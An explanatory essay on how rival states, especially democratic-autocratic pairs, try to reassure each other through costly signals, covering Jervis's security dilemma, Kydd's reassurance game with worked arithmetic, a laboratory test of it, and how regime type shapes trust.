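# Costly signals and reassurance between democratic and autocratic rivals, from the Cold War to the AI race

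## Why states that want peace can fail to convince each other

In international relations, reassurance is action meant to convince a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) traces the problem of reassurance back to Thucydides, who thought that Spartan alarm at the growth of Athens had made their war inevitable. American and Soviet leaders spent four decades trying to work out whether the other side was frightened or predatory. American and Chinese officials now ask the same question about each other, over Taiwan and lately over artificial intelligence.

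Much of the theory divides states into security seekers, which prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative rival, and greedy states, which prefer to exploit it. Real governments rarely fit either type exactly, but the division makes it easier to see the problem that a security seeker often cannot prove it is one.

### Two frightened states

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) is the standard account of that difficulty. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. Unlike a householder who puts bars on the windows, a state that builds a fleet to protect itself also alarms states that meant it no harm.

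Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas for Britain "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis thinks the British were half right, because Germany did build its ships against Britain. But the British often overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and merchant ships would be to the Royal Navy in any quarrel, whatever London intended. German admirals knew this well.

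The dilemma can become a spiral after each side has responded to the other for a few years. In the spiral model, two states that want only safety arm against each other because each mistakes the other's fear for aggression. Each government knows that its own weapons are for defence and assumes that its rival knows this too, so when the rival objects, the government concludes that the rival must have aggressive plans. Jervis found this reasoning almost word for word in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, which would make a Soviet protest evidence of guilt. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with him, and cited the Bible on the guilty who flee when no man pursues.

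Peace can fail even when both states reason well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a game in which two players each choose a dovish or a hawkish action. A normal player does best when both play dove, and worst when it plays dove and the other plays hawk. A bad player always plays hawk. Neither player knows which kind the other is. If either thinks the other is likely enough to be bad, both play hawk in the game's only equilibrium, even when both are normal. Mistrust on one side is enough, because a state that trusts its rival but knows that the rival distrusts it expects the rival to arm, and so arms too.

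Scholars disagree about how many real conflicts start this way. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, using a model in which states interact only once, expected such tragedies to make up a small share of all conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this result may not hold when states deal with each other repeatedly. If a state cannot tell that its rival has misread one of its moves, conflict between peaceful states can be quite likely even if misreadings are very rare.

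### A greedy rival

The deterrence model describes the opposite problem, in which the rival really is greedy and takes each concession as proof of weakness. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a teaching handout on American foreign policy, compares the two models. In a spiral, a state punishes its rival in the hope of better behaviour and gets worse behaviour, while in the deterrence model it makes concessions with the same hope and gets further demands. War may follow when the appeaser finally decides to stand firm, because by then the rival no longer believes its warnings. The practical advice is to conciliate in the first case and refuse to yield in the second.

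A government that has learned about spirals of mutual fear can see one where there is none, as Britain did with Hitler. Partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, British leaders supposed that he wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis judges that their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but that it helped destroy Europe.

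According to the handout's rules of thumb, concessions are most dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows that it is one, when its claims have no legitimate basis, when it is already strong, and when the concession would help it take more. These rules are sensible, but to apply the first, a state must already know whether its rival is an aggressor, which is what it is unsure about.

Watching a rival's actions usually doesn't reveal its motives either. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that the hope of gain and the fear of loss can produce the same hostile acts. The Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 seemed to be a defensive response to American nuclear strength and the threat against Cuba. Later research indicated that Nikita Khrushchev also wanted them to put pressure on the Western powers in West Berlin, an offensive aim. But he had defensive reasons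 for caring about West Berlin, since he wanted to keep West Germany free of nuclear weapons and prop up the East German regime. Historians disagree about his motives even with the archives open, and President Kennedy had to judge them within thirteen days and without those records.

Jervis adds that reassurance cannot always work. If each side feels safe only when its army is larger than the other's, at least one will be afraid even if both sincerely want peace.

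### Cheap talk and costly signals

A state that wants peace cannot convince its rival just by saying so, because a greedy state has every reason to say the same thing. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) made the general point that states on the edge of war have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Game theorists call statements "cheap talk" when they are equally easy for an honest and a dishonest speaker to make.

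Acemoglu and Wolitzky recall an exchange at the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed and suggested that China's had. The Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, said that Taiwanese separatists and outside forces were altering the status quo, not the mainland. Both men may have been sincere, but a greedy state would have said the same things as a state that only wanted security.

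A security seeker needs a costly signal to convince its rival. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that the signal must be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender. It need not be costly to an honest one. The signal is informative because of the difference between the two costs, so even a large sacrifice may carry no information if both senders would bear the same cost.

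Suppose, using invented numbers, that gaining a rival's trust is worth 10 to both a security seeker and a greedy state. If an act requires either kind to give up 8, both will perform it, and the rival learns nothing even though the sacrifice is considerable. If it requires either to give up 12, neither will perform it. But if a security seeker would give up 3 and a greedy state 12, only the security seeker will act, and the rival can tell which kind of state it faces. This outcome is called a separating equilibrium. Scrapping landing craft might come close to it, because a state with no wish to cross the water gives up rather little, while a state planning an invasion would have to abandon its plan.

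Most real acts only make a state seem more or less likely to be trustworthy, without proving it either way. Still, Kydd (2000) showed formally in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

### Four kinds of cost

The sender of a costly signal can incur the cost at once or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether the sender keeps its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) combined these two distinctions to identify four kinds of cost. Fearon had described two of them, tying hands and sinking costs, in 1997, and Quek added the other two.

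A state *ties its hands* when it sets up a penalty that it will suffer only if it breaks its word. It usually does this by making a public commitment, which creates audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for going back on it. Kydd has suggested that a leader could reassure a rival by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology, so that the leader's own public would punish a later attack.

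*Sunk costs* are those the sender has already incurred and cannot recover, whatever it does next. Unilateral cuts in armed forces are the standard example. A state that disbands ten divisions loses the protection they gave, even if its intentions were good all along.

*Installment costs* are costs the sender will bear in the future, all at once or over a long period, whether or not it keeps its word. Yoder includes secret peace talks in this category because a leader who opens them runs a continuing risk that the news will reach a hawkish public. Installment costs are weaker than sunk costs in one respect, since the sender may find a way to avoid them later.

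The sender bears *reducible costs* at the start but can recover them later by doing what it said it would do. Quek's examples all concern threats, such as building bomb shelters, which become useful if war comes. A peaceful equivalent would be spending heavily to turn a tank factory into a tractor factory. The state recovers the money if it sells tractors but loses it if it goes back to making tanks.

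Many acts combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example, building an American nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost, while maintaining it brings installment costs, including the risk of accidents.

Quek also tested how people respond to each kind. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost attached to the threat, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly", and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry the threat out. The average ratings were these:

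| Kind of cost | Free (0) | Low (2) | High (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs made a threat more credible than one with no cost when the cost was low. Installment costs made no statistically significant difference even when they were high. These results may not apply to half-hearted gestures of peace between real rivals, because the participants were judging a threat, and Quek deliberately left the countries unnamed to keep out the prior suspicions that dominate any real rivalry.

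### Why threats are easier to believe than assurances

Most research on signalling concerns threats. In what Yoder calls coercive bargaining, two states already know that they want the same thing, such as a piece of territory, and each tries to look more willing to fight for it. A state that means its threats can often signal this at little cost. A leader who publicly vows to defend a city, and intends to, never suffers the consequences of breaking the vow. Money spent on troops is not wasted either, because a state that would really fight can use them.

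The steps that would reassure a rival can also put an honest state at risk. Arms cuts expose it to that rival and to third parties. An arms control treaty is informative only if its terms favour the other side, which leaves the honest state vulnerable, because a greedy state would also sign a treaty that favoured itself. Buying only defensive weapons might be safer, but where defence is cheaper, many greedy states would buy the same weapons. The leading weapons of a period also often serve attack and defence equally well.

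Audience costs help less than one might hope. A hawkish public will punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but it has little reason to punish one who abandons a concession to the enemy. Yoder reports that experiments showing audience costs for assurances later failed to replicate. Allies could punish the leader instead, if they dislike the broken promise and can do without the alliance. A public commitment to pacifism also limits how a leader can respond to other, less peaceful neighbours.

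Honest states hold back or send weak signals, which greedy states can copy without giving up much. Yoder adds two further obstacles. A rising power has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do once it is strong. A rival also may not know which of a state's aims explains a given act. Nazi Germany, for example, presented its early expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans, which other governments could imagine was a limited goal.

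Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. The argument is mostly theoretical and rests on a survey of the signals scholars have proposed. Yoder grants that how often states find low-cost or high-cost signals is an empirical question.

### Mixed pairs

A democracy here means a state whose citizens can remove their rulers through competitive elections, and where opposition parties, courts and a free press can contest what the government says. An autocracy is a state whose citizens cannot remove their rulers this way. A mixed pair is a democracy and an autocracy that are rivals, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, Israel and Egypt in 1977, or the United States and China.

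Autocracies differ among themselves, and so do democracies. Stalin answered to nobody, whereas Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964. Unlike an American president, an Israeli prime minister has to hold a governing coalition together. Several studies cited by Quek find that autocrats can also face audience costs when they break their word. Whether a foreign rival notices and believes in those costs depends partly on what it thinks of the regime.

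Anyone judging an act of reassurance in a mixed pair, whether in 1963 or in 2026, can therefore ask four questions about it:

1. What did the act cost an honest sender, including the risk that the rival would exploit it?
2. What would the same act have cost a dishonest sender? If the answer is "about as much", the rival had little to learn from it, however large the sacrifice.
3. What could the rival observe? A cost that the rival cannot see or verify gives it no reason to change its mind.
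4. How did the rival's view of the sender's regime shape its reading of the act?

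## Kydd's reassurance game and its laboratory test

Kydd studied reassurance with a two-round game. Two states first decide whether to cooperate on something fairly small. After seeing what the other did, they decide whether to cooperate on what matters most to them. In an example of Kydd's that Yoder quotes, the first round might be a trade treaty and the second a security treaty. Kydd published the game in 2000, with Mikhail Gorbachev's dealings with the West as the main case, and returned to it in chapter 7 of a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

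Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, assigned simple numbers to the game and then paid students to play it. With these numbers, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to derive the main results.

### A single round

Each state chooses to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other is choosing. What it gets depends on both choices and on its own type:

| What happens | Payoff to a security seeker | Payoff to a greedy state |
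|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the rival defects | −1 | −1 |

The two types' payoffs differ only in the top two rows, and being exploited hurts both equally. In a single-round game, a greedy state defects because it does better that way whatever its rival does. A security seeker wants to match its rival's choice, whether that is to cooperate or defect.

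Each state knows its own type but not the other's. Trust, written t, is the probability it assigns to the other being a security seeker. Suppose security seekers cooperate and greedy states defect. A security seeker that cooperates then gets 2 with probability t and −1 with probability 1 − t, for an average of 3t − 1. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, for an average of t. Cooperation is worth the risk only if 3t − 1 is at least t, so t must be at least 1/2.

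Below that level, two security seekers both defect and get 0, although each could have had 2.

### Adding a smaller first round

Kydd's solution is to let the states try cooperating on a less important issue first. The first round's payoffs are those in the table multiplied by α, the stake. If α is 0.5, the first round matters half as much as the second.

Reassurance works fully in a separating equilibrium, where security seekers cooperate in the first round and greedy states defect. If both states cooperate, each knows the other is a security seeker, and both cooperate again in the more important second round. If either defects, both defect in the second round. This equilibrium holds only if neither type would do better by behaving like the other.

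A greedy state might fake good intentions by cooperating in the first round. This lowers its payoff by α whatever the rival does, because it gets 1 instead of 2 against a cooperator and −1 instead of 0 against a defector, with both differences multiplied by the stake, α. In return, it can exploit a trusting rival in the second round for a payoff of 2. The probability that the rival is a security seeker, and so will be fooled, is t, which makes the expected gain 2t. Faking therefore brings no net gain if α is at least 2t.

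A security seeker could play safe by defecting in the first round. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains it α if the rival also cooperates and loses it α if the rival defects, for an average loss of α(1 − 2t). In return, it has a probability t of mutual cooperation in the second round, which is worth 2. It therefore does at least as well by cooperating if α(1 − 2t) is no more than 2t.

Putting the two conditions together, when t is below 1/2 the stake must satisfy:

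2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

Both types want a prize worth 2t. To get it, the greedy state has to give up α, while the security seeker gives up only α(1 − 2t), because it likes mutual cooperation and has some chance of getting it immediately. The security seeker gives up less whenever t is above zero, so there is always some stake that it is willing to risk and a greedy state isn't.

With t = 0.2, the lowest stake that works is 2 × 0.2, or 0.40, and the highest is 0.4 divided by 0.6, or about 0.67. Two states that each think the other is 80% likely to be a predator can still find out whether it is, provided the first round matters roughly half as much as the second. With t = 0.1, the limits are 0.20 and 0.25.

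| Trust (t) | Lowest stake that works | Highest stake that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The window narrows as trust falls but doesn't close. Kydd therefore concluded, in a passage that Yoder and Haynes quote, that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Distrustful states have to start with a smaller issue. In the bottom row, though, they would need an issue worth between 10 and 11 percent of the main one, and governments probably couldn't measure its value that precisely.

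Cooperating in the first round of this game is a risk for a security seeker, which loses if it has misjudged its rival. If the rival reciprocates, the security seeker immediately comes out ahead by 2α. A reassuring act can therefore benefit the side that makes it, and a historian cannot conclude from a concession's good outcome that making it carried little risk.

### When one side trusts more than the other

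So far both states have trusted each other equally, which is unlikely in a real rivalry. Suppose that state A thinks there is a 0.1 chance that B is a security seeker, B thinks there is a 0.3 chance that A is one, and each knows the other's estimate. The same arithmetic applies to each state separately. A's stake must lie between 0.20 and 0.25, and B's between 0.60 and 1.50.

These ranges do not overlap, so no common stake can make both sides reveal their types. If the stake is 0.22 for both, a greedy B will cooperate, giving up 0.22 for a prize worth 0.6, so A learns little from B's cooperation. If the stake is 0.8 for both, a security-seeking A won't cooperate, because it would be giving up 0.64 on average for a prize worth 0.2.

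Unequal stakes solve the problem. If A risks 0.22 and B risks 1, security seekers on both sides will cooperate and greedy states on both sides will defect. B has to risk more because it is the more trusting side. If B is greedy, thinking that A might well be a security seeker means it expects to gain more from deceiving A, so it takes a larger stake to deter it. A is too frightened to risk much.

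When the less trusting side's trust, p, is below 1/2, a common stake works only if the other side's trust is at most p/(1 − 2p). That limit is 0.33 when p is 0.2, but only 0.125 when p is 0.1. Deeply suspicious rivals can therefore reassure each other with matching concessions only if they are almost equally suspicious. Equal cuts, which negotiators often insist on because they look fair, may fail to reassure anyone when the rivals' levels of trust differ, because the risks are equal.

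This calculation uses Yoder and Haynes's payoffs and is not Kydd's own. Yoder and Haynes assume equal trust for convenience, and report that Kydd's 2005 book drops the assumption without changing the substantive results. The calculation also shows that security seekers can still identify each other when trust is unequal. But with these payoffs, when the gap in trust is wide, they can do so fully only if the two sides can take different risks.

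### Other ways the game can end

The separating equilibrium is one of several possible outcomes.

If trust is at least 1/2 and the stake is below 2t, both types cooperate in the first round. With trust at 0.6 and a stake of 0.5, for example, a greedy state gives up 0.5 for a prize worth 1.2. Because both types cooperate, neither state learns anything about the other from the first round. Security seekers still cooperate in the second round because they already trusted enough to do so, and four times in ten they meet a greedy state and get exploited. A pair on good terms may therefore need a more serious test than a pair on bad terms, since a greedy partner has more to gain by passing an easy one.

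If trust is low and the stake is above the window, both types defect in both rounds because the first step is too dangerous. Pessimists expect this outcome everywhere.

If trust is low and the stake is below the window, greedy states cooperate in the first round some of the time. If they always cooperated, cooperation would carry no information, and a suspicious rival would defect in the second round anyway, so they would gain nothing. But cooperation would be fully convincing if greedy states never cooperated, and they would then gain by faking it. Security seekers respond by cooperating in the second round only some of the time. Each cooperative act raises trust a little, and some of those who rely on it get cheated.

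Defection by everyone in both rounds is also an equilibrium at every level of trust and every stake, because a state that is sure the other will defect gains nothing by cooperating alone. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, on the grounds that players who trust each other enough would be unlikely to settle on it when a better one is available. That seems reasonable for two people in a laboratory who can both see the payoffs, but it is a bigger assumption about two governments after thirty years of hostility. Kydd shows that reassurance is an equilibrium, which does not mean that rivals will reach it.

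### Too cheap or too dangerous

Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, think this approach is too hopeful. They hold that great powers can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so have to prepare for the worst. Applied to signals, their argument is that a gesture safe enough for a frightened state to make is also safe for a greedy state to copy, while one dangerous enough to deter the greedy state will deter the frightened one too. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem".

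Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, applied the argument to weapons, claiming that a state can show its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. Optimists had usually supposed that reassurance is easiest when the weapons are distinguishable and defence has the advantage. Montgomery argued that a defensive advantage does not help, because greedy states then buy defensive weapons too, and a peaceful state has to make very large concessions to stand out. Montgomery's examples were the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies.

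Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, went further in a 2015 International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. He argued that great powers rarely make meaningful arms cuts, partly because cuts make them look irresolute. Governments tried and failed to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference, and a great power with many missions needs both kinds anyway. Joining an institution reveals little about a state's intentions, since the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties for those that broke the rules. Even if a state could read its rival's present plans, a new leader or a shift in power might change them.

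Rosato's position has not softened since. In *Intentions in great power politics*, Rosato (2021) applied the argument to cases from the Bismarck era to the end of the Cold War. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) concluded that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

With the payoffs above, Kydd's game always has a stake large enough to deter imposters but small enough for honest states to risk. Pessimists who claim that signals are always too small to be convincing or too dangerous to send are right about very small and very large stakes, but they have not shown that nothing lies in between. A rational state should raise its trust when it sees an act that security seekers are more likely to perform than greedy states, so it cannot go on assuming the worst. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent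 as a theory of rational states. They note that Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay published a formal model in its defence in 2013, but that model allowed the states only cheap talk. Kydd also answered Rosato directly in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), a response to Rosato's earlier article on the "inscrutable intentions" of great powers.

This reply leaves some of the pessimists' points unanswered. In the game, a state keeps the same type in both rounds, so it doesn't address Rosato's worry about the next leader. A state that reassures its rival today has proved nothing about its next government.

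Rosato also argues that a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. In Kydd's terms such a state would count as greedy, since it would rather exploit cooperation than return it. This keeps Kydd's model consistent, but an observer who correctly concludes that a rival is motivated by fear still doesn't know which type it is.

The claim that some stake always works, whatever the level of trust, depends partly on the second-round prize being worth the same to both types, namely 2. For the rising powers that Yoder discusses, it may be worth more to the greedy type. Suppose a greedy state expects to be so strong by the second round that exploiting its rival would be worth 4. The stake needed to deter it doubles from 2t to 4t, while the most that a security seeker will risk does not change. No stake then works if trust is below 1/4. At t = 0.2, for example, the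 first-round stake would have to be at least 0.80 to expose the greedy state, but a security seeker will risk no more than 0.67.

Kydd's 2000 article allows for this, because its result holds only where trustworthy states are more willing than greedy ones to take risks. A greedy state may be willing to take the bigger risk if it stands to gain enough later. So the dispute with the offensive realists is partly about facts, in particular how much a greedy state can gain later by behaving well now.

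As a remedy, Yoder suggests that the worried state keep up some limited containment whatever its rival does. A greedy state then can't escape all opposition by pretending not to be greedy, so it has less reason to pretend. Other theorists have looked for acts that a rival can't easily exploit, including domestic reforms.

Yoder also objects to the example of the trade treaty. Two states may want the same things in trade and opposite things in security, in which case cooperation on trade is weak evidence of their intentions on security. If so, rivals need a minor issue that is the right size and also involves the same ambitions as the major one, and there may not be many of those.

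### The laboratory test

Before 2020, hardly anyone had tested whether people respond to signals as the game implies. Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, for 18 sessions at an economics laboratory at Purdue University. They repeated the game 24 to 43 times in each session, which produced 8,046 observations.

In each game, the computer paired participants at random and made each one a security seeker or a greedy player. The chance of being a security seeker, which represented the level of prior trust, was one in three, one in two or two in three. Players knew their own type and the odds for their partner. The stake varied at random among 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 2. In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting a cooperator, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. For greedy players, the top two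 amounts were swapped. These amounts are the payoffs in the first table, shifted and scaled, so the same stakes should work.

After the first round, players learned what their partner had done and guessed the partner's type, earning $0.50 if they were right. They also said how sure they were, from 50 to 100 percent. Then they played the second round.

Yoder and Haynes chose conditions favorable to the theory, partly because pilot sessions using only the lowest level of trust had produced far less cooperation than it implied. According to the theory, security seekers should have cooperated in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stake, and pairs of security seekers should have always cooperated in the second round in 14 of them.

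The results followed the pattern Kydd's theory implies. Security seekers cooperated in the first round at about the same rate for stakes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often above that. Greedy players' cooperation began to fall at lower stakes, dropping sharply between 0.2 and 0.4. Cooperation at a higher stake was therefore stronger evidence that a player was a security seeker. Security seekers made up less than 60 percent of cooperators at a stake of 0.2 and nearly 85 percent at a stake of 2. Players' trust also rose more after a partner cooperated at a high stake than at a low one. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stake was in the middle of the range.

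But they didn't do it very often. With all levels of trust combined, the highest rate was just over 40 percent, at a stake of 0.6. With high trust, the rate peaked at 54 percent, at a stake of 1. In that condition, security seekers should have been willing to cooperate in the second round even if they had learned nothing from the first, yet nearly half of the pairs failed.

Low trust made cooperation less likely. When the chance of meeting a security seeker was one in three, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at stakes between 0.4 and 1. Under the formula, any stake from 0.67 to 2 should separate the types at that level of trust, so all of these pairs should have cooperated at stakes of 0.8 and 1.

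Kydd had said that initial mistrust need not prevent reassurance, but the experiment's results count against this claim. They don't refute the game's logic. Yoder and Haynes point out that the window narrows as trust falls, so people who make mistakes should fail more often at low trust. The results do suggest, however, that the window people can use in practice is smaller than the one in theory, and that it may close before trust reaches zero. The lowest level of trust in the experiment was one in three, and governments in a bitter rivalry may well start lower.

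Much of the shortfall came from players who were too pessimistic. Security seekers defected 43.4 percent of the time in conditions where cooperating in the first round would have earned them more, given how the other participants behaved. With high trust and a stake of 0.6, for example, cooperating in the first round brought an expected $0.91, against $0.65 for defecting.

Yoder and Haynes compared the beliefs of these cautious players with those of the players who had cooperated. After seeing a partner cooperate, the cautious players raised their trust by 0.189 on average, and the cooperators by 0.254. The cautious players guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators. Ordinary dislike of risk may account for some of the caution, but it would not explain why the cautious players were worse at judging other people. Players did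 not seem to learn, since their behaviour hardly changed between the early and late games of a session.

The more common this kind of pessimism is, the more sensible caution becomes, even for players who don't share it. If 43 percent of security seekers defect out of excessive fear, a player who knows that two in three of the others are security seekers has only about a 38 percent chance of meeting one who will cooperate.

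Yoder and Haynes therefore reject offensive realism as an account of what anarchy forces every rational state to do, but they think it may describe how some people behave. Worst-case thinking seems to them to be a disposition that only some decision-makers have, and they suggest looking for its causes in psychology, national culture and domestic institutions.

The players were students playing for a dollar. Yoder and Haynes argue that this strengthens their finding about the direction of the effects, because experienced officials should follow the logic at least as well as undergraduates do. The size of the effects is less certain, since officials might respond to signals more strongly. But the laboratory left out much that would make reassurance harder. The players had no history with each other, no advisers urging caution and no voters or party rivals to answer to. They also knew exactly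 how much trust was justified because the computer gave them the odds, whereas a government has to estimate those odds from what it believes about the rival's leaders and the system that put them in power.

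## How a rival's regime type shapes trust and the reading of signals

A rival's regime type can affect both how much a government trusts the rival before seeing a given signal (its prior) and how much it learns about the rival's intentions from that signal.

### One concession, two starting points

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, separates these effects. Suppose a rival makes a concession that a security seeker would be four times as likely to make as a greedy state would. An observer whose trust is 0.5 starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the rival is a security seeker. The concession multiplies those odds by four, to 4 to 1, which is a trust of 0.8. An observer whose trust is 0.1 starts with odds of 1 to 9, and the same concession raises them to 4 to 9, which is a trust of about 0.31.

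Both observers reason correctly and learn the same thing from the concession. But the second would still refuse to cooperate in the single-round game of the last section, where a security seeker cooperates only if its trust is at least 1/2. For a single concession to persuade the second observer to cooperate, it would have to be nine times as likely to come from a security seeker than from a state that is not one.

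| How likely the act is from a security seeker, compared with a greedy state | Trust afterwards, starting at 0.5 | Trust afterwards, starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times as likely | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 4 times as likely | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 times as likely | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Equally likely | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Half as likely | 0.33 | 0.05 |

A rival's regime type can determine which column an observer starts in. It can also determine the row, for example if the observer thinks a dictator could make the concession today and reverse it next week.

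A cool response to a concession doesn't show whether the observer had little trust to begin with or learned little from the concession. An observer whose trust ends up at 0.31 may have started at 0.1 and learned a lot, or started at 0.3 and learned almost nothing. If the problem is a low prior, a second concession may help. Two independent concessions, each four times as likely to come from a security seeker as from the other type, raise trust from 0.1 to 0.64. If the observer thinks either type would make the concession, repeating it won't raise trust.

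### Why democracies distrust autocracies

Democracies have fought many wars against autocracies but very few, if any, against each other. Scholars call this pattern the democratic peace and disagree about its cause. On one account, governments infer a rival's aims abroad from how it governs at home. Risse argued in *Democratic Peace* that democracies partly create their own friends and enemies this way. They expect a government that relies on elections and compromise to compromise with foreigners too, and one that imprisons its opponents to be just as harsh abroad. An autocracy with modest aims would then be distrusted even if it had done nothing abroad to warrant it, and might arm in response.

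John Owen's *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace* (1994) stressed that each side's perception of the other is what counts. In 1812 many Americans saw Britain as a monarchy, and the two countries went to war. By the Venezuelan border crisis of 1895, after Britain had widened the vote, many Americans saw a fellow democracy and wanted a settlement. Rosato, by contrast, includes the Anglo-American rapprochement among the supposed friendships in which both sides kept mistrusting each other and struggling for advantage.

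People can also come to see a rival as autocratic after relations with it worsen. Ido Oren (1995), in *The Subjectivity of the "Democratic" Peace*, pointed out that American political scientists, including the future president Woodrow Wilson, had admired Imperial Germany's system of government before the First World War. Americans came to think of it as an autocracy largely as relations soured. If Oren is right, some of the distrust that scholars attribute to regime type existed before the rival was seen as autocratic.

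In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), Mark Haas placed regimes on a scale instead of dividing them into two types. He argued that the further a rival's ruling ideas are from leaders' own, the more threatened those leaders feel. They expect conflict with an ideologically distant rival and fear that its ideas will spread at home. Parties in the same country can differ in their distance from a rival. In the 1930s, many British and French conservatives feared communism more than Nazism and resisted an alliance with Moscow that the left was readier to accept. A change of government can therefore change a state's prior beliefs about a rival.

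Survey experiments can isolate the effect of describing a country as a democracy. For *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks told 762 British and 1,273 American adults about a country that would soon have nuclear weapons, describing it to some as a democracy and to others as a non-democracy. About 34 percent of the British respondents supported a military strike on the non-democracy, against 21 percent for the democracy. The American figures were about 53 and 42 percent. Respondents saw the democracy as less of a threat and thought it more wrong to attack. The effect is large for a one-line change to the scenario, although many Americans still supported striking the democracy.

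The word "democracy" may also carry racial associations. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate But Unequal*, argued that Americans who read it picture a mostly white population, and that this largely explains their reluctance to attack. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reexamined the data and disagreed. In an earlier survey, people had described the imaginary country in their own words before being asked about race, and none had mentioned skin colour. Respondents were also not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one. This evidence goes against the racial explanation, at least for the American public as a whole.

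### Why autocracies distrust democracies

An autocratic government also worries that a democracy with no plans to invade may still want the regime to fall, or may encourage the regime's opponents simply by existing.

Chinese officials call this danger "peaceful evolution". In the late 1950s the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said in speeches that he hoped communist rule would peacefully give way to freedom. Mao Zedong circulated translations of the speeches to senior colleagues in 1959 as a warning. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, Deng Xiaoping told a foreign visitor that Western countries were fighting a third world war without gunsmoke, meaning they were trying to turn socialist countries capitalist. A 2013 party directive, known as Document No. 9, warned officials against constitutional democracy, Western ideas of journalism and civil society.

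Friendly acts can look hostile to a government with this fear, because trade, student exchanges and visiting journalists are how peaceful evolution would work. When President Bill Clinton asked Congress in 2000 to approve normal trade relations with China, one argument was that joining the World Trade Organization would make China freer. A Chinese official who feared subversion could reasonably conclude that a hostile America would offer trade at least as readily as a friendly one. The offer would then belong in one of the last two rows of the table, which cover acts that leave the observer's trust unchanged or lower it.

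The fear also makes it harder to classify states as either security seekers or greedy states. An American government might want no Chinese territory and still hope that the Communist Party loses power. It would be a security seeker towards China, but the Party would see it as a predator. A promise not to attack addresses only the military danger. The democracy can't fully remove the political danger, because it doesn't control its newspapers, churches or exile groups.

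Events have sometimes supported the fear. Muammar Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a way of leaving Libya defenceless.

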